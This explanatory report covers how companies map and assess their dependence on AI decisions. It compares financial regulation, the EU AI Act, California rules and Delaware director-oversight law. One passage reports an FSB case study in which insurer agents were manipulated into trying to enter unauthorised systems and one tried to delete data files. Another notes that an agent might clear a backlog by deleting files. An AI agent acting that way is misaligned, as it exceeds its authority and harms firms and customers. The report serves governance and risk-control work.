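# Mapping and Assessing a Company's Dependence on AI Decisions

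## What it means to depend on AI decisions

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or shape operational decisions, such as which insurance claims to pay, which job applicants to interview, and which card payments to block. Mapping a company's dependence on AI means finding the software that does this, linking it to the decisions it affects, and working out how the company would fare if the software failed or began to give bad answers. Control Risks, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, believes that most organisations can say where AI adds value but few can say where they depend on it. It offers no figures for this, but dependence is much harder to identify than value.

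Financial supervisors have done the most to define the terms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June 2026. The final version, published on 15 October, recommends 12 voluntary practices, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists. The board wrote for banks, insurers and similar firms, but its basic concepts would apply equally well to a haulage firm or a hospital.

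### AI systems, use cases and agents

An AI system is software that infers from data how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or actions, whereas ordinary software follows only rules that people wrote. For example, an insurer's program that pays every windscreen claim below a sum chosen by a manager is ordinary software. If the program instead estimates the cost of a repair from patterns in thousands of past repairs, it is an AI system, because nobody wrote the rule it uses. The person using the program may not notice the difference. Insurers long relied on rule-based systems, and the Financial Stability Board describes AI gradually replacing or supplementing them, with growing use in claims handling, underwriting and fraud detection.

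*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) uses a bank loan to illustrate how an AI system reaches a decision. Developers run a learning algorithm on the records of past borrowers, some of whom repaid and some of whom did not. The algorithm finds which patterns of transactions went with repayment and produces a model that uses a new applicant's records to estimate the probability that they will repay. Another part of the system then weighs that probability against the bank's objectives, for instance by comparing it with a cut-off, and approves or refuses the loan. Caetano and colleagues call the model and this decision step together the AI system. A company that examines only the model will miss the cut-off, which is often the one place where a manager's choice still directly affects the decision. Their definition also includes systems that automate an intermediate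 decision, such as one whose risk score determines which files an auditor opens.

An AI use case is one AI system used for one purpose in one business process, so the same system may have several use cases. For example, a general-purpose assistant might polish letters in the marketing department and summarise injury reports in the claims department. The company may care very little about the first use case and a great deal about the second.

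An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, using other software, with limited human direction. A chatbot that only drafts a letter is not an agent, but a system told to chase a missing repair estimate is one if it then looks up the garage, writes the email, reads the reply and updates the claim file. The Financial Stability Board points out that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and can make an error in any of them. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final text's warning that an agent's abilities also shift over time as it gains new tools or receives new instructions. The June draft had advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version drops that advice and tells firms that agents do not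 reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The deletion was sensible, because an employee told to "clear the backlog" knows not to do it by deleting the files, and an agent may not.

An AI inventory is the record a company maintains of its AI systems and use cases. The Financial Stability Board suggests in the June draft that an entry can cover the purpose, the people accountable, the data, the customers and business lines affected, and any other systems or suppliers the use case relies on. For AI agents, some banks also list the tools each agent can access. Large banks tend to keep the inventory in dedicated software, while some banks with less AI use a spreadsheet.

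The contents of the inventory matter more than its format. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), they apply to AI that a firm builds, AI that a supplier provides, AI embedded in another system, and AI that staff use to support their decisions. Companies easily overlook AI that came inside another product or that staff adopted on their own, because nobody signed a contract specifically for AI.

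Even a complete inventory lists only software and its purposes. A decision map also links each business decision to the AI systems that make or shape it and to the person accountable. The remaining step is to judge how heavily the company depends on each link, and there are two separate kinds of dependence.

### Dependence for continuity and dependence for judgement

A fictional motor insurer illustrates the difference. It receives 10,000 claims a month, or 500 on each of 20 working days. An AI system assesses every claim, and the insurer bases payments on those assessments. The insurer employs eight claims handlers, so there are 62.5 claims per handler per day, which leaves less than eight minutes for each in an eight-hour day without a break.

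A company depends on an AI system for continuity if the work would stop or slow unacceptably without it. The insurer almost certainly does. If the system goes down at nine on Monday morning, 500 claims still arrive that day, and a backlog forms immediately unless a handler can assess a claim from scratch in under eight minutes. Another 2,000 claims arrive by Friday evening.

A company depends on AI for judgement when the outcome follows the AI's output, even if a person formally decides. This dependence is harder to spot because work doesn't stop. A handler opens the file, sees the system's assessment and approves the payment, and the company records a human decision. It was really a human decision only if the handler might have reached a different figure and acted on it, and at this pace there is reason to doubt that. The Financial Stability Board lists several misconceptions that undermine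 oversight, including the belief that human involvement makes it effective. It also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Surveys of how many decisions are automated will not detect dependence on AI where a person still formally decides. In a Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized European companies, respondents described only 2% of decisions as fully automated, while 61% of the companies said that AI helps them to take decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*. The 61% could include a manager who glances at a forecast and then ignores it, and one who has followed the software's staff rota unchanged for a year. Both would truthfully say that a person decides, although only the second depends on AI for judgement.

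A company can depend on AI for continuity or for judgement without depending on it for both. A company whose AI system sorts several thousand incoming letters and emails a day into the right queues depends on it for continuity, because the post room could not keep up without it. But the staff who open the messages decide for themselves what to do with them, with little influence from the sorting. A company that hires a dozen people a year and lets software rank the applicants depends on AI for judgement if its recruiters only ever interview the top five, because the software then decides who has no chance of the job. It hardly depends on the software for continuity, since without it someone would spend a few afternoons reading applications and hiring would carry on.

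The distinction matters most when a company looks for a remedy. An insurer worried about outages might sign up a second AI supplier and switch over when the first one fails. That could solve the continuity problem without reducing dependence for judgement, since the handlers would approve the second system's figures without questioning them. Reducing dependence for judgement requires reviewers with the time, information and standing to disagree.

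Depending on AI decisions can also change who has authority within a company. In the traditional arrangement that Caetano and colleagues describe, the board sets strategy, management turns it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules and use discretion where the rules don't cover a case. When AI takes over the front-line work, developers encode management's objectives and the system learns its own detailed rules from data. Managers may then be unable to read the rules that determine how their company treats customers. Caetano and colleagues also say that all discretion disappears. That fits the scoring models of 2022 better than current systems, which can read a customer's letter and respond to its contents. Current systems still leave room for discretion, but staff no longer exercise it.

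### Use, materiality and risk

The best recent figure for how many companies use AI comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Other surveys give different numbers because they ask different people and count different things as use. Benaich (2026) says in *AI adoption in 2026* that there is no single adoption rate.

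Nine in ten of the same executives said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years, and the executives' personal use averaged an hour and a half a week. Most of these firms had therefore probably not come to depend on AI for continuity. They may still have depended on it for judgement, since a firm can hand its decisions to a ranking or a score without any change in headcount or output.

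Whether a company should worry about a particular use of AI depends on materiality and risk. Materiality is how important the use case is to the company's viability, critical operations and legal duties. A critical operation is one whose disruption would seriously harm the company, its customers or the wider system. According to the Financial Stability Board, judging materiality typically means asking how critical the operation is and then how much the AI matters within it, because AI may do only a minor task in a critical operation, such as sorting documents. Risk refers to the features of a use case that can cause harm, whether or not the use case is important to the business. Features to consider include the system's autonomy, its access to other systems and to sensitive data, and how feasible it is for people to oversee it.

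Three use cases at the motor insurer show how these come apart.

Everyone in the building uses a writing assistant to tidy up emails, so it would rank first among AI tools by number of users. But its materiality is close to nil, because without it emails would take slightly longer to write and contain more typing errors. The risk is also low, as long as staff do not start pasting injury reports into it. That would be a new use case and would need its own entry in the inventory.

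Only eight people work with the claims system, but the AI takes part in all 10,000 claims a month, and every payment depends on it. Its materiality is very high because paying claims is the insurer's critical operation and its main legal duty to customers. The risk is also considerable, because a systematic error would affect many customers before anyone noticed a pattern.

The third use case is an agent that renames scanned documents and files them in the right customer folder. If it stopped, the filing would become untidy but the business would go on. To do this job, however, the agent can open and alter every customer folder, including the bank details and medical letters inside. The Financial Stability Board likewise warns that an agent on a low-materiality task could do significant harm to the firm or its customers if it acts outside its limits, by accident or otherwise. In one of the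 board's case studies, reported by DIGIT, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A company that tests only its material use cases would not test the filing agent for such behaviour.

It helps to assess dependence separately, even though it overlaps with materiality and risk, which firms may assess together. The Financial Stability Board, for example, includes how far people rely on a system's outputs, and how easily the firm could substitute something else, among the factors that affect risk. An AI fraud check may be highly material to a payments company, but the company barely depends on AI to keep checking for fraud if it has kept its old rule-based check in working order and can go back to it within minutes.

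### How dependence builds up unnoticed

Few companies decide to become dependent on AI. Control Risks says dependence usually grows out of everyday adoption, and calls this "silent dependency". Developers begin to use AI to write code, customer teams to draft replies, and risk teams to summarise evidence. The work speeds up, and the company gradually loses track of where judgements are now made and which activities would fail without the tool. This is a consultant's description and not a measured result, but regulators have observed something similar. According to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the Financial Conduct Authority found that some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, and that adding it afterwards left gaps in accountability. Employees also adopt AI tools without permission, and the company has no record of this "shadow AI".

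The motor insurer could have become dependent on its system gradually. Handlers start by asking the system for a second opinion on windscreen claims. Its figures look right, so they stop checking the small ones. A manager extends its use to dented doors and later to all other claims. When a handler retires, nobody hires a replacement because the queue is still clearing. New recruits learn to review the system's assessments but not to make their own. Each step is reasonable and too small to concern the board of directors. By the end, the company cannot pay its customers without the system, and fewer people remain who could tell when it is wrong. The Financial Stability Board's final report lists this loss of skill among the risks of AI.

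Suppliers can deepen a company's dependence on AI decisions without the company doing anything. A software update may add AI to a product that the company bought years ago for another purpose. A supplier may also replace the model inside an existing AI product without adequate notice, as the Financial Stability Board warns. The claims system an insurer tested in March could then be running a different model by June under the same name. Under the framework that US state bank supervisors released in September 2026, examiners should therefore look beyond the initial approval and ask whether a bank keeps monitoring its AI as models, data and vendors change, according to Mondaq's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework*.

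Materiality drifts in the same way. Firms often try AI first in non-critical work and extend it to critical operations as they grow comfortable with it, so a use case's original rating can become badly out of date. Under the Financial Stability Board's June draft, firms would reassess materiality at regular intervals and after certain events, such as a decision to scale up. The insurer had one clear event of that kind, when the manager extended the system to all claims. Neither the handlers' decision to stop checking small claims nor the unfilled vacancy would have triggered a review. Only the regular reassessment could have caught those changes, and only if the person doing it asked the handlers how they actually work.

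## What regulators expect companies to record

A review of how the claims handlers really work needs a record to start from, and regulators were asking financial firms for parts of that record long before they wrote anything about AI. American supervisors told banks to list their mathematical models. Britain, Australia and the European Union later made financial firms map what their most important services depend on. Much of what supervisors wrote about AI in 2026 extends these duties to a new kind of software, so a firm that has kept its older records up to date has already done part of the work.

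The documents differ in legal force. A regulation or prudential standard binds every firm within its scope. Supervisory guidance describes what a supervisor would like to find, and a firm may take another approach if it can show that it works. The difference is smaller in practice because the supervisor that wrote the guidance also inspects the firm.

### Model inventories

On 4 April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because people misuse a sound one. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory. This included credit scores and the formulas banks used to value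 their mortgages. The supervisors told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired, with each model's purpose, limits and test dates.

The agencies withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, along with three related documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Banks had relied on SR 11-7 heavily for 15 years, and their model inventories are still a reasonable place to begin an AI record. The Financial Stability Board suggested in its June draft that firms could document their AI in an existing model inventory, or in a register of systems or suppliers.

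A model inventory is a poor guide to dependence, though, because it lists models rather than decisions. If the motor insurer had kept one, the inventory would show that the insurer uses a model to estimate repair costs, that the model is unreliable for vintage cars, and that an analyst tested it in March. It would not show that the handlers had stopped checking small claims, or that payments would stall without the model.

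### Maps of critical operations

Resilience rules come closer, because firms have to start with a service and identify what it depends on. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority have applied such rules since 31 March 2022 to banks, building societies, larger insurers, payment firms and the biggest investment firms. Each firm identifies the services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or endanger the firm or the market, and sets a limit on the disruption it will accept. It then maps the people, processes, technology, buildings and information behind each service, and tests whether it could stay within the limit in a severe but plausible scenario. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their limits.

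Australia's standard, CPS 230, has applied to banks, insurers and pension fund trustees since 1 July 2025. It leaves firms less choice. An insurer, for example, must treat claims processing as a critical operation unless it can justify doing otherwise. For each critical operation, the firm sets tolerances for the longest interruption, the largest loss of data and the lowest level of service it would accept during a disruption. It documents the people, technology, information, facilities and suppliers that the operation needs and how these depend on one another. It also sends the regulator a register of its most important suppliers every year.

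The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to about 20 kinds of financial firm since 17 January 2025. A firm must document every business function that relies on information technology, the systems that support it and the dependencies between them, and must review this record at least once a year. It must also identify the processes that depend on outside technology suppliers and keep a register of all its contracts for technology services. The authorities can demand to see the register.

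These rules already cover AI because they don't distinguish it from other software. Suppose the motor insurer sets a tolerance of two working days for assessing a new claim. Its map of the claims operation would show the eight handlers, the AI system, its vendor, the cloud service that hosts it and the link to the bank. A manager looking at that map should soon ask how the handlers would assess the 1,000 claims that arrive in two days, or 125 each, if the AI system were down.

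The same map would be little help in assessing how far the insurer relies on the system for judgement. If the system ran for a year without interruption but underestimated every repair to an electric car, the insurer would stay within all its tolerances. It could also meet all its mapping duties while its handlers approved one low figure after another. For that problem, a company has to turn to the newer documents on AI, some of which offer much more than others.

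### Australia's letter on AI

The most pointed of these documents is a letter that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) sent on 30 April 2026 to every firm it supervises. In late 2025, APRA had examined selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees. All were actively adopting AI in work such as claims triage, loan processing, fraud detection and software engineering, but APRA (2026) found that their controls had not kept pace.

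It found that some firms relied heavily on a single provider for many AI use cases, and that few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would replace a critical provider. Contracts often contained little about audit rights, changes to the model or notice of incidents. Because AI is increasingly built into other software, firms could not always tell which foundation models, training data or fourth parties it relied on.

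The regulator was equally critical of how firms governed the systems they did know about. Many boards were still learning enough about the technology to challenge management, and boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations. Because firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology", they were weak at monitoring models after launch, controlling changes and retiring old systems. Assurance staff took samples at one point in time, although a model's performance can degrade between samples. Many firms had no technical means of preventing staff from using AI tools outside the approved framework, and relied on written policy or on detecting breaches afterwards.

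APRA's letter uses words like "few" and "some" instead of counts, so readers can't use it to estimate how common any weakness is. It is still unusually good evidence, because a supervisor can ask for documents that a survey company never sees. APRA chose large firms and offers the lessons to others that may be at an earlier stage. Smaller firms probably have fewer specialists to trace their suppliers, although they may also have handed less of their work to AI.

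Following its review, APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of both AI tools and AI use cases. A list of tools alone would have one entry for a general-purpose assistant, however many departments had found new uses for it. The regulator also expects someone to own each system from design to retirement, and people to be involved in high-risk decisions. Firms should map the whole AI supply chain, down to fourth parties. Boards should see monitoring reports with defined triggers for action when AI does not perform as expected. Where AI supports a critical operation, the firm needs a credible fallback.

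That last expectation would be hard for the motor insurer to meet if it were Australian. Claims processing would be a critical operation by default, and the insurer could not credibly plan to have its handlers do the work by hand, because each would have 125 claims and the recruits have never assessed one. It would have to hire or retrain people, keep a simpler rule-based system ready, or show that it could safely postpone some of the work.

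The letter is best read as APRA's view of what binding standards already require, since it creates no new law. APRA does not cite CPS 230 in it, but discusses critical operations, that standard's central concept, and notes that most firms accept that existing standards apply to AI. APRA also warns of stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risk in proportion to their size and complexity.

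### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board cannot supervise or fine banks. In the June draft, it called its 12 voluntary practices a menu and said it did not intend to set an international standard, but it also "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them.

DIGIT reproduces the final list of twelve practices. Four concern the whole organisation: strategic direction, accountability, risk management, and the ability to adapt as the technology changes. The other eight cover the life of an AI use case. The firm assesses the use case's risks and importance, chooses suitable technology, looks after the data, makes sure it can explain the results, tests and monitors performance, maintains human oversight, protects the system against cyber attack, and manages the suppliers.

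Most of the record-keeping falls under the third practice, on risk management. Under the draft, a firm documents each AI use case throughout its life, in more detail where materiality and risk are higher. For generative AI, which produces text, images or code, the board also suggested that firms may keep successive versions of the instructions they give a model, along with its settings. Suppose someone rewrites the instructions for the motor insurer's claims system and average payments rise by a tenth the next day. If the insurer has kept the previous version, staff can compare the two and restore the old one. If a supplier controls the instructions, the insurer may never learn that they changed, so the board recommended contracts that require suppliers to pass on such information promptly.

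The first practice leads to a different kind of record, which the board of directors has to write. In the draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested that directors set limits on AI when they decide how much risk the firm will take. These limits could include forbidden uses, such as fully automated decision-making in critical areas of the business. The Board also wanted directors to revisit earlier decisions not to use AI. If a company records those decisions, it can check later whether anyone has quietly reversed them. The motor insurer had never recorded a limit on its claims system, which its managers extended step by step.

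According to DIGIT, the final report added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The changes on agents are the best documented. The board's draft had already proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a threshold, GMA News reported in June. CNA describes a firmer final text, in which more intensive human oversight is critical for higher-risk uses and firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

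This means the company records a trigger for each agent, which is the kind of action that requires a person's approval. The insurer's filing agent might rename and move documents freely but need approval before it deletes a file or touches a customer's bank details. Without this record, nobody can later check whether the agent kept to its trigger.

The final text drops the "synthetic employees" advice, which had only suggested that firms could consider adapting their personnel controls to agents but still attracted criticism. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other capital-market firms, answered the consultation on 21 July. It accepted that some controls on agents may look like controls on staff, but it wanted firms to concentrate on accountability, on tracing what an agent did, and on oversight that matches the risk. Whatever persuaded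 the board, the deletion has a practical advantage, because a personnel file is a bad template for an agent's record, with no place to list the systems the agent can alter.

### The gap in American guidance

American federal supervisors, by contrast, left the newest AI out of their new guidance. The Federal Reserve issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to replace SR 11-7. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is mainly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, and for smaller ones whose complex models expose them to significant model risk. The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model to exclude simple arithmetic and processes that follow fixed rules.

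SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving" in a sentence quoted by the law firm Davis Polk. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the guidance still covers other AI. It therefore applies to a machine-learning score that flags suspicious card payments, but not to an assistant that reads an applicant's accounts and drafts the credit assessment, or to an agent that collects the accounts, writes the assessment and forwards it for approval.

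A bank that recorded only what SR 26-2 covers would have good records of its statistical models but none of its AI agents. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have to decide for themselves how to handle agentic AI. The agencies promised in April to ask for public comment on AI "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

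Despite the exclusion, federal supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, and the exclusion would not protect a bank whose AI agent sent money to the wrong customers. But banks have no advance description of the records that would satisfy an examiner. State-chartered banks can work from the state supervisors' September framework. For other banks, it is prudent to list generative and agentic systems in the same inventory as the models and mark which entries SR 26-2 covers.

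### Singapore's proposed guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. They would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and their use of AI. Firms would identify where they use AI, keep an accurate and current inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it.

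In a December 2024 paper, the authority linked reliance to how much autonomy the AI has and how far people remain involved. Reliance in this sense comes close to dependence for judgement, and few other authorities rate it separately. The motor insurer would score high on it even though a handler approves every payment, provided the rater looked at what the handlers do and not only at the procedure.

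These guidelines would not have the force of law, though the authority could consider a firm's compliance when judging how well it manages risk. The authority proposed a 12-month transition from the date of the final version, so a firm in Singapore should first check whether that period has begun. FF News reports that the authority has also released a toolkit and a handbook through MindForge, an industry consortium, and will set up a working group on newer technologies such as agentic AI.

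### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies well beyond finance. Most of its heavier duties fall on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. A company that uses a system in its work is a deployer, and its main duties concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include software that filters job applications, evaluates staff, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or scores individuals' creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

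The Act's high-risk list does not include motor insurance or claims handling. The insurer's claims system, which it depends on most, would therefore probably not count as high-risk, while a program that ranks a dozen job applicants a year almost certainly would. The Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and its test does not consider how much a company depends on a system. A company that recorded only its high-risk systems under the Act could miss the one whose failure would stop its business.

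Deployers of high-risk systems have to do the following:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions, and make sure that any data they feed it is relevant and representative;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to carry it out;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to endanger people, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs that the system generates, as far as they control them, for at least six months;
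- tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them.

Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how often they will use it, who could suffer harm, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The assessment resembles an entry in a decision map, although its reader is a market regulator rather than the company's management.

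No general duty requires a private company to list all its AI systems. But it can hardly comply with the law without a list, because it has to know which systems are high-risk and notice when a use changes. If the insurer's personnel department began ranking applicants with the general-purpose writing assistant, the insurer could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on much heavier legal duties. An inventory organized by tool would not show this change, because the assistant was already on it.

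The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to move the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Legislators have already moved both dates once, so a company planning around either should check the Act's current text. The details of the list are also in dispute. GFMA cites a March 2026 opinion in which the European Central Bank called for excluding simple statistical methods such as logistic regression because people can readily interpret them. Many traditional credit scores use logistic regression. Deployers who break the rules on high-risk systems risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

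### Two Californian rules

California has no equivalent of the EU Act, but two of its regulations affect ordinary employers and show how much a company's duties depend on the definition of an AI decision. The first is an amendment to the state's civil rights rules that took effect on 1 October 2025 and applies to employers with at least five staff. It covers any computational process that makes a decision about someone's job or helps a person to make one. Ranking software counts even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Employers must keep the data from such systems for at least four years.

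The second is part of the state's privacy rules and requires compliance from 1 January 2027. It applies to businesses above certain thresholds that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing, education, employment and health care. These businesses must give notice beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its result and, with exceptions, let people opt out. But the rule covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It does not apply if a person is involved, which the regulation defines as knowing how to interpret the output, reviewing it along with other relevant information, and having the authority to change the decision.

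That is one of the clearest legal tests of dependence for judgement. The recruiter who only interviews the top five would struggle to pass it without reading the lower-ranked applications. Employers have a strong incentive to say their recruiters pass, and supporting that claim would take evidence of how long recruiters spend on each application, what they look at besides the score, and how often they depart from it.

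### Whether examples harden into rules

Companies that face so many documents worry that the voluntary ones will become mandatory. GFMA raised this concern in its July letter to the Financial Stability Board. It broadly supported the 12 practices but objected to the detail around them, such as the case study of large banks with dedicated inventory software, the long list of things to document, and the named cyber security frameworks. An examiner looking for a benchmark could mistake these illustrations for requirements. GFMA asked the board to label them as examples and to let each firm decide the scope and detail of its inventory.

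GFMA also feared duplication, because large banks already have frameworks for models, suppliers, technology and compliance and would gain little from a separate one for AI. Authorities define basic terms differently, so a global bank may have to classify the same software in several ways. GFMA wanted the board to distinguish between AI systems, AI use cases and AI features inside larger products.

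GFMA represents the firms that would bear the cost, but there is reason to take its worry seriously. In August the law firm Skadden advised financial institutions to consider comparing their governance with the board's draft and keeping a central AI inventory. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects the practices to influence supervisors. Such advice can turn optional practices into a norm before any supervisor acts, because compliance officers don't want to explain why their firm lacks something its competitors have. In Australia, the inventory was already a minimum expectation six weeks before the board published its draft.

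Regulators adjust their expectations to the firm and its use of AI. The Financial Stability Board expects more of large, complex firms and of AI in critical functions, and accepts that smaller firms may apply only some of the practices or adapt them. APRA likewise ties its expectations to a firm's size, scale and complexity. The American agencies allow the most flexibility. Under SR 26-2, according to KPMG, they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but only where insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a breach of the law.

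The Financial Stability Board can't give that assurance because it doesn't employ the examiners. Its text on proportionality covers how much a firm should do, but GFMA is concerned about who will decide whether the firm did enough. The industry has the stronger argument on that point, and only national supervisors can settle it.

The industry's case is weaker on the inventory itself. Proportionality can reduce an entry to a single line, but a firm cannot show that a use is trivial unless it knows the use exists. GFMA reasonably asks for lighter documentation of low-risk and internal productivity tools. The filing agent at the motor insurer looks like an internal productivity tool, but it can open every customer's medical letters. The firm would have to record it and examine its access before deciding that it needed no further attention.

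GFMA's complaint about suppliers is harder to answer because firms often cannot obtain a model's training data or test results, and may lack the bargaining power to demand better contracts. APRA found the same lack of transparency but still expects firms to map the full supply chain. A firm can satisfy both by recording what it asked for and what the supplier refused, so that whoever approves the system can at least see what is missing.

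The main documents compare as follows.

| Authority | Document | Legal force | What the company must or should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial regulators | Operational resilience rules, in force since 2022 | Binding on banks, larger insurers and some other firms | Important services, limits on disruption, and the resources behind each service |
| Australian regulator | CPS 230, in force since July 2025 | Binding on banks, insurers and pension trustees | Critical operations, tolerances, resources and main suppliers |
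| APRA | Letter on AI, April 2026 | Expectations that rest on binding standards | AI tools and use cases, owners, fallbacks and the supply chain |
| EU | DORA, in application since January 2025 | Binding on financial firms | Functions that rely on technology, their dependencies, and supplier contracts |
| Financial Stability Board | Twelve sound practices, October 2026 | Voluntary | AI use cases, their materiality and risk, who is accountable, and limits on use |
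| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | SR 26-2, April 2026 | Guidance, mainly for banks above $30 billion | Models and their validation, but not generative or agentic AI |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | AI risk guidelines, proposed November 2025 | Guidance for financial institutions | AI inventory, with ratings for impact, complexity and reliance |
| EU | AI Act, high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Binding on deployers in any sector | System logs and incidents, and for some deployers a rights assessment |
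| California | Civil rights rules on employment, in force since October 2025 | Binding on employers with five or more staff | Data from automated decision systems, for four years |
| California | Privacy rules on automated decisions, from January 2027 | Binding on businesses above set thresholds | Notices, explanations, and evidence of any human involvement the business relies on |

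## Why directors, investors and insurers ask

A company that no AI rule covers may still have to account for its dependence on AI. Its directors have a legal duty to oversee the business, and shareholders who think they neglected that duty can sue or vote against them. The insurers that would pay for such a lawsuit also ask about the company's dependence on AI.

### The duty to have a reporting system and heed it

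The best-developed law on this duty comes from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. In 1996 the state's Court of Chancery ruled on a shareholder suit against the directors of Caremark International, a health care company, and lawyers still call such suits Caremark claims. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board, and must then pay attention to what they learn from it. They breach the duty if they set up no system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. The shareholder must show bad faith, not just carelessness. In a later case about McDonald's, the court extended the duty to senior managers for the areas they run.

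The Delaware Supreme Court showed what a breach can look like in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The case concerned a listeria outbreak that killed three customers of Blue Bell, a company that made little besides ice cream. According to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, the directors had no regular time to discuss it, and management gave the board some favourable reports but not others that were much worse. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent regular government inspections. The court found this showed only that management was following standard requirements, and it let the case go ahead. It asked only whether the directors had tried to set up a reporting system, not whether the system had worked well.

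The motor insurer could end up in a similar position. Its directors might hear every quarter that the claims system is clearing the queue faster, but not that the handlers have stopped checking small claims. Whether a court would be as severe with them probably depends on the kind of harm. Delaware judges give directors wide freedom to take business risks but no freedom to disobey clear legal obligations. An outage that annoys customers is mostly a business risk, unless it makes the insurer miss a legal deadline. A system that underpays customers could break the law for months while the business runs smoothly, so directors may have more to fear from dependence for judgement than from dependence for continuity.

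Directors who do ask for reports are in a strong position, as a case against Boeing's directors shows. Shareholders sued after a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 above Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. Workers had removed its bolts for a repair without recording it, and had not put them back. The complaint contained 95 pages of allegations about routine reports to the board, which the shareholders presented as warnings that the directors ignored. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the court saw the reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, add that the court agreed with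 Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The law firm of Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley represents Boeing, but the two accounts agree on the ruling.

Few of these claims reach trial. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog describes a July 2025 case against Meta's directors and officers as perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company director to do so, almost 29 years after the original ruling. Some claims do survive a motion to dismiss. In September 2025 a Delaware court refused to dismiss oversight claims concerning the drug maker Teligent, according to *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026).

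### No ruling on AI so far

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about a failure to oversee AI by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In June, *Operational AI Washing* (Coleman, King and Janvier, 2026) also reported no final decision, but predicted that the courts would apply the existing principles unchanged.

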